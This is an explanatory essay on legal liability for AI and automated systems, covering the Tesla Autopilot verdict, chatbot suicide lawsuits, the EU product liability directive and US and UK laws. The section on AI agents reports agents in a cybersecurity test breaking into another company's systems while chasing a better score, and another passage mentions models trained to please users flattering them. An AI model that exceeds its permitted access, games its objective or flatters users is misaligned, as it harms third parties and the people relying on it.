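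The argument about incentives is partly right. Suppose a feature prevents 100 crashes and causes 20 by making drivers complacent. The manufacturer may have to pay for the 20, but it is paid for preventing the 100 only through the price of the car. If buyers undervalue the feature, liability could keep a useful product off the market. But under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs needed to show an alternative design, not that Tesla should have removed Autopilot. An alternative such as suspending Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would have kept nearly all of the benefit.

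General-purpose AI models make the problem harder. A model with hundreds of millions of users will eventually play a part in almost every kind of harm, so all of these harms are foreseeable if described broadly enough. The developer's main protection is then the requirement of a reasonable alternative, because a claimant must still identify something the developer should have done differently.

### The damages and the appeal

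The jury put the total loss at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with evidence about other accidents, statements by its chief executive Elon Musk, and its handling of the crash data. In February 2026 Bloom refused, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which is openly critical of the company, adds that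 she had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025. The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla.

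Much of the dispute is about the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the jury heard the case only under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In Tesla v. Banner (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected a punitive damages claim over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. Tesla's supporters say the facts of the two cases are nearly identical.

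Florida also generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom compared the $200 million punitive award with the whole $129 million loss, so it fell below the limit. The Chamber would compare it with Tesla's share of the loss. In the Chamber's example, a company that is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but, under the judge's approach, could face $3 million in punitive damages. On the other hand, punitive damages are a response to the company's own conduct, and the driver's recklessness doesn't make that conduct any better.

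The possible results differ greatly (in millions of dollars):

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total from Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| The court applies the limit to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| The court allows punitive damages only equal to compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| The court removes the punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
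| The court rules that Tesla is not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last result would settle in Tesla's favour whether a driver-assistance system that works as designed can be defective. The middle three would leave the finding of a defect in place. The court could also order a new trial, which would leave the question open.

### Social media platforms

A car is obviously a product, but it's less clear whether software is. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, ruled on a large group of claims that social media had harmed young users. She found that the platforms were not "products", so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. But she let the negligence claims go ahead, because a company can also be careless in designing a service. A month later, the federal judge handling a parallel group of cases instead examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some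 product claims.

The choice between strict liability and negligence affects what the injured person has to prove. Under strict liability, they have to prove that the design was defective, however careful the company was. In a negligence case, the company's conduct matters too, including what its staff knew about the risks and what they did in response. In either case, it helps the company little to show that its recommendations or notifications worked as intended.

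In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. This jury divided responsibility between two companies, whereas the jury in the Tesla case put most of the fault on the driver.

The verdict was about one person, so it does not conflict with the research that found no significant average effect of ranking on political hostility. A platform could harm one user badly and have little effect on most others. The verdict also does not decide the claims of other young people, who have to show that the platforms harmed them. Lawyers call a trial like this one a bellwether because both sides use the result to estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

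### Chatbots

Social media companies mostly distribute what other people write, whereas a chatbot company's own model produces the words. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a claim is about a product's design or about speech, which the US Constitution protects.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots and that their design was unsafe for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Because courts assume a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case early, the ruling did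 not establish what caused Garcia's son's death.

Some features, such as age checks, are clearly design, while a single sentence in a conversation looks like expression. But training shapes how a language model responds. If a company rewards a model for pleasing users, and the model then agrees with someone it should challenge, the harmful sentence is also a result of the design. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that a claimant might separate design from expression by comparing models that differ only in their training.

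The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and failed to respond safely when he was in danger, and that OpenAI released the model without enough safety testing. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Other families and users have brought similar claims, and California courts have coordinated a group of the cases so that one judge can handle their shared issues.

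OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It argues that he misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also disputes that it owed the legal duty the negligence claim depends on.

The misuse defence depends on foreseeability. If OpenAI could reasonably have expected teenagers in distress to confide in ChatGPT, that use was foreseeable even if its rules prohibited it, just as it was foreseeable that people would use Autopilot on ordinary roads despite what Tesla's manual said. But foreseeable use does not prove a defect. The family would still have to show what a safer design would have done and that it would probably have made a difference. The referrals to help may show that OpenAI took precautions, or that the system had repeatedly detected a danger and let the conversation continue.

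A more basic question is whether OpenAI had a duty to protect its users. Courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from harm they did nothing to cause, so OpenAI can argue that it should not have to supervise its users' mental health. The families can reply that this rule does not apply, because they allege that OpenAI's own product made the danger worse.

State governments have also gone to court. Kentucky's attorney general, for example, sued Character Technologies in January 2026 and accused it of putting children at risk. A state that sues under consumer-protection law can challenge a company's general practices and what it told the public. It therefore does not always have to prove what caused one person's death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. (Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy.)

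### AI agents

Courts have had less time to consider AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has tested that allegation yet.

The argument will probably depend on how the risk is described. OpenAI may not have been able to predict which company its agents would attack or how, but researchers have known for years that systems trained to score well can do so in ways their makers did not intend. If a court describes the risk as agents leaving the test in search of a better score, California's claim becomes much stronger. California would still have to show which safeguards a careful developer would have used. The case also has no one like McGee, to whom the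 jury assigned most of the fault because he was inattentive.

### What court cases can show

A trial can bring out evidence that nobody else can get, such as internal records and sworn testimony. The jury in the Tesla case learned how often McGee had ignored warnings and how easily he had cleared them. But juries don't have to explain their reasoning as a judge or an accident investigator would, so an engineer could not tell from Tesla's 33% share of the fault which change would have made the car safe enough. Tesla argues that it deserves a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories lacks support.

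Most disputes end before a verdict. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, McGee settled with the people he injured, and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it means no court decides whether the product was defective.

Settlements also distort the record of who wins. Suppose 100 people sue a company, which settles the 60 cases with the most damaging evidence and goes to trial in the other 40. If it wins 30 of those, it has won 75% of its trials, even though it thought most of the claims were strong enough to settle. Trial results can also make the claims look stronger than they are, if claimants' lawyers choose their most sympathetic clients for the first trials.

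Early rulings are also easy to over-read. A judge who lets a case proceed has decided only that the claim could succeed, and a jury's verdict does not bind the next jury. In 2023, a California jury sided with Tesla in a case over a different fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Appeals courts settle questions of law for the courts below them, but they have decided few of these cases. The Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that how far a company must go to make its product foolproof is an old question in product law. The Eleventh Circuit could clarify the answer for Autopilot, but its reading of Florida law would not bind the California courts that are hearing the ChatGPT cases.

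## Laws that decide who pays

A legislature can decide in advance who pays for a whole class of harm, instead of leaving courts to divide fault after someone gets hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires all 27 member states to make manufacturers pay when their defective products, including software, cause harm, even if the manufacturers were careful.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.) AI systems already on sale by then stay under the older rules. But if a manufacturer substantially modifies one, through an update or through the system's own continued learning, the system counts as a new product from then on.

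The European Union's product liability directive makes manufacturers pay only if the product was defective, so it is narrower than the strict liability in Shavell's models. Someone injured by a product that was not defective gets nothing under the directive. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, refer to separate schemes in some countries for people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A country could set up a similar scheme for AI.

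### Which products and losses count

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

Information does not legally count as a product, which could matter for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its model's answers are information too. An injured user could reply that the answer did not exist until the software ran, and that the new directive covers harm from running software. The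 user's argument seems stronger the more training shaped the answer, but courts have yet to decide.

The directive also covers only some kinds of loss:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A screening tool misses an illness and the patient gets worse | Yes, if the tool is defective |
| A defective chatbot causes a medically recognised mental illness | Yes, unless courts treat its answers as information |
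| A defective AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money or is impossible |
| An AI agent deletes a company's files | No, because the directive protects only people and excludes data used for work |
| Pricing algorithms make customers overpay | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A risk model singles out foreigners for fraud checks | No, because discrimination alone is not enough |

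People whose losses the directive excludes have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if a defect in the agent injured someone, but not if the defect caused them to lose their savings.

### Defects in products that work as designed

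Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. The court asks what the public at large may expect, so it matters less whether the ordinary consumer is the doctor or the patient.

Meeting the manufacturer's own specification is not a defence. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, which safety rules applied to it and how people could be expected to use it, including when they lose concentration. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, courts also consider whether it failed to do so. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product is not defective just because a better one exists.

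Courts also have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker of Matthias's robot dog, which taught itself to gallop and ran into a child, would therefore probably have to pay compensation, but this would not establish whether anyone was to blame.

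### One patient's claim

Suppose that in 2027 a developer starts selling the screening tool from the earlier example. It catches 95% of ill people, as specified, and Anna is one of the 500 it misses. Doctors find her illness a year later, when it is harder to treat, and she sues the developer. She has to prove that she suffered damage, that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

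Several presumptions in the directive make this easier. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, such as when a glass bottle explodes. Anna can't use this presumption because, according to the label, one ill person in 20 should expect a wrong all-clear. The presumption therefore helps people hurt by a breakdown but not those hurt by normal operation.

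A court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the developer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence. A claimant can rely on a safety rule only once it applies, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act. Medical devices have their own safety rules, so Anna may not need the AI Act.

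To get evidence from the developer, she only has to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose what is relevant and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. She could ask for the tool's results at different thresholds. In the earlier example, a lower threshold would have caught 300 of the 500 missed patients, so before anyone looks at her score, there is a 60% chance that it would have caught her. Her score would settle the matter. If the tool raises an alarm at 0.50, the lower threshold is 0.30 and she scored 0.36, the lower threshold would have caught her. (If only the hospital kept her score and she isn't suing the hospital, she would need other laws to get it.)

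The claimant may still face technical questions she can't answer. If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, Article 10 requires the court to presume it once she shows that it is likely, so she doesn't have to explain how the model works. This could help a lot in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability.

The presumption helps more with facts hidden inside the model than with the choice of threshold. If Anna suspects that the training data contained few patients like her, she may be unable to prove what effect that had. But everyone knows the threshold, and the court has to judge for itself whether the public was entitled to expect a lower one, even though it would cause 19,800 more false alarms. Her case would be much stronger if the tool caught only 70% of ill people in her minority and the label gave only the overall figure of 95%.

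The developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the developer did not have it. The defence does not cover a miss rate that the developer printed on the label, and it is unlikely to excuse a weakness that ordinary tests on minority patients would have revealed.

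If Anna wins, the developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes her. It also cannot pay less because a doctor was careless too, although a court may reduce the sum if Anna ignored obvious symptoms. In the Tesla verdict, by contrast, the company owed only its 33% share of the compensation. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe an injured bystander the full compensation and would have to try to recover part of it from the driver.

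### Why the deployer usually falls outside

The directive puts liability on manufacturers first. Importers and others in the supply chain can be liable too, mainly when the manufacturer is outside the EU or can't be identified. A hospital that only uses the tool is in none of these groups, even if it chose the threshold and ignored its doctors' complaints.

A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer in a few situations:

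- It puts its own name or brand on the product.
- It builds the product for its own use.
- It substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Moving the threshold probably isn't a substantial modification if the developer's risk assessment allowed for it. Adapting a tool made for adults so that it screens children could be one, because that changes the tool's purpose and creates new risks. If the hospital hasn't substantially modified the tool, Anna can sue it only under national law, where she will usually have to prove negligence.

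### When a model supplier answers for someone else's product

Many AI products contain a model from another company. Under the directive, the supplier of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. American courts apply a similar rule. A component supplier is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective.

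Suppose a company builds an app that uses another company's AI model to recommend drug doses, and a wrong dose harms a patient. If the model often invents doses in any app, it is probably a defective component. If the model normally declines to answer when it is unsure, but the app's maker told it always to give a number, the fault is in the app's design. The case is harder if the model works well in English but badly in Finnish, and its supplier published only the English results. The app's maker should have tested the app in Finnish, but the supplier knew which languages it had not tested.

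In the third case, it seems fair to hold the supplier liable if it marketed the model for medical use in Finland, and much less fair if it had never heard of the app. But suppliers often don't know how customers use their models. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company cannot see what others in the chain are doing. Liability gives suppliers a reason to ask how their models are used, though it could also lead them to refuse medical customers altogether.

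David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to address, because each worked on only one module. The interviews can't show how often this attitude leads to injuries, but they suggest that a rule that makes each company responsible only for its own part could leave nobody checking how the parts work together.

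Because the injured person can sue either company, they can still seek compensation if one company is bankrupt. The two companies can then argue about how much each should pay. A small software supplier may agree by contract with the product's manufacturer that it will not have to reimburse the manufacturer, but this does not affect the injured person's claim.

Suppliers can also be liable for discrimination, which the directive leaves to other laws. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which supplies software for screening applicants. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. That early ruling did not establish that the software discriminated.

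### Progress in the member states

Each EU country has to write the directive into law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

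If Anna's country misses the deadline, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep excluding the state-of-knowledge defence, so a Finnish manufacturer can be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easing the conditions for the presumption in complex cases. The directive expressly lets countries depart from the defence, but it doesn't expressly let them change the presumption. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the two proposals are lawful.

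### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped Anna sue the hospital. Suppose the developer had told hospitals to check missed cases every month, but this hospital never did, and the tool's results got worse after the hospital bought a new scanner. If Anna proved that the hospital had broken its duty and that this had probably affected her result, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the result. Courts could also have ordered companies and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

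The proposal covered any loss for which national law allowed a fault-based claim, so it could have helped some victims of discrimination or financial loss. But victims would still have had to prove fault, so it would not have helped Anna if the developer and the hospital had both been careful.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The European Parliament debated the decision in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability law that also covers testing and development.

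The charger is a poor example for reviving the proposal, because the product liability directive already covers exploding chargers and defective software. Kokalari's argument also has a weakness, because the AI Act sets safety requirements and penalties, but its fines go to the authorities and do not pay for Anna's treatment. The strongest reason for reviving the proposal is that people harmed by careless deployers still depend on national rules and may be unable to prove what happened inside a system. The best reason for leaving it withdrawn is that it would have added another layer of procedure for a fairly narrow benefit.

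### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. The government can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

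While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks them to take over, it must give them enough time, and they stay immune until that time runs out. This avoids the situation in Beckers and colleagues' study, where people blamed drivers who had no time to react.

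Regulators can fine the company, demand changes or withdraw the authorisation, but the company is not simply prosecuted in the driver's place. It does commit an offence if it hides safety information or gives false information. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

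This law is the most generous of these to victims of harm without malfunction, because an injured pedestrian only has to show that the car caused the accident, not that it was defective. The approach works because car insurance is already compulsory and a crash is easy to notice. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot or a medical screening tool, since many people who become ill would have become ill anyway.

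The Act would not have shifted responsibility in the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot needed a driver who was watching the road. It does ban marketing that could lead people to think such a car can drive itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

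Companies sometimes make such an argument. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information on fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. Because the tribunal needed no special law to do so, AB 316 may change few results. The law's main value is probably that victims no longer have to spend time and money fighting the argument.

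The law applies to both developers and deployers, so a hospital in California could not avoid a negligence claim by saying that the tool acted on its own. The hospital could still show that it had used the tool carefully. The law doesn't give Anna a new claim or set out whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The US Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. The proposal closest to the European directive is the AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds on which individuals and attorneys general could sue developers. Because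 the bill covers defective design, people harmed by an AI system that was operating normally could use it. The bill also has sections on deployers' liability and on unfair contract terms that limit liability. States could keep stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Hawley later proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, in response to AI agents that hacked into other organisations' systems. They announced it on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

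Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A developer that tested its agents reasonably well and missed a weakness would probably not be liable under that standard. At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. He also warned that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which legislators wrote for people. Some senators worried more about falling behind China.

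A third proposal would work through regulators. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes negotiations over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, injured people could lose protection under state laws without gaining a right to compensation. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026). Later that month, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that he called "morally binding", but a moral commitment does not give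 injured people grounds to sue.

In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If Congress does not pass these bills before the new session begins in January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The new bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

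### How soon the laws will produce evidence

A statute shows what lawmakers decided, but not whether victims get paid or products become safer. The European directive covers only new products, so Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that court decisions will take some time to clarify what the directive means in practice. A claim like Anna's could begin only after the tool had missed her illness and a doctor had found it.

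Researchers could compare claims in member states that adopted the law on time with claims in those that were late. They would learn more about compensation than about safety, because a company that sells the same software across Europe will probably design it for the strictest country. Injury rates could then fall in the late countries too, and a simple comparison would make the law look ineffective even if it had reduced injuries.
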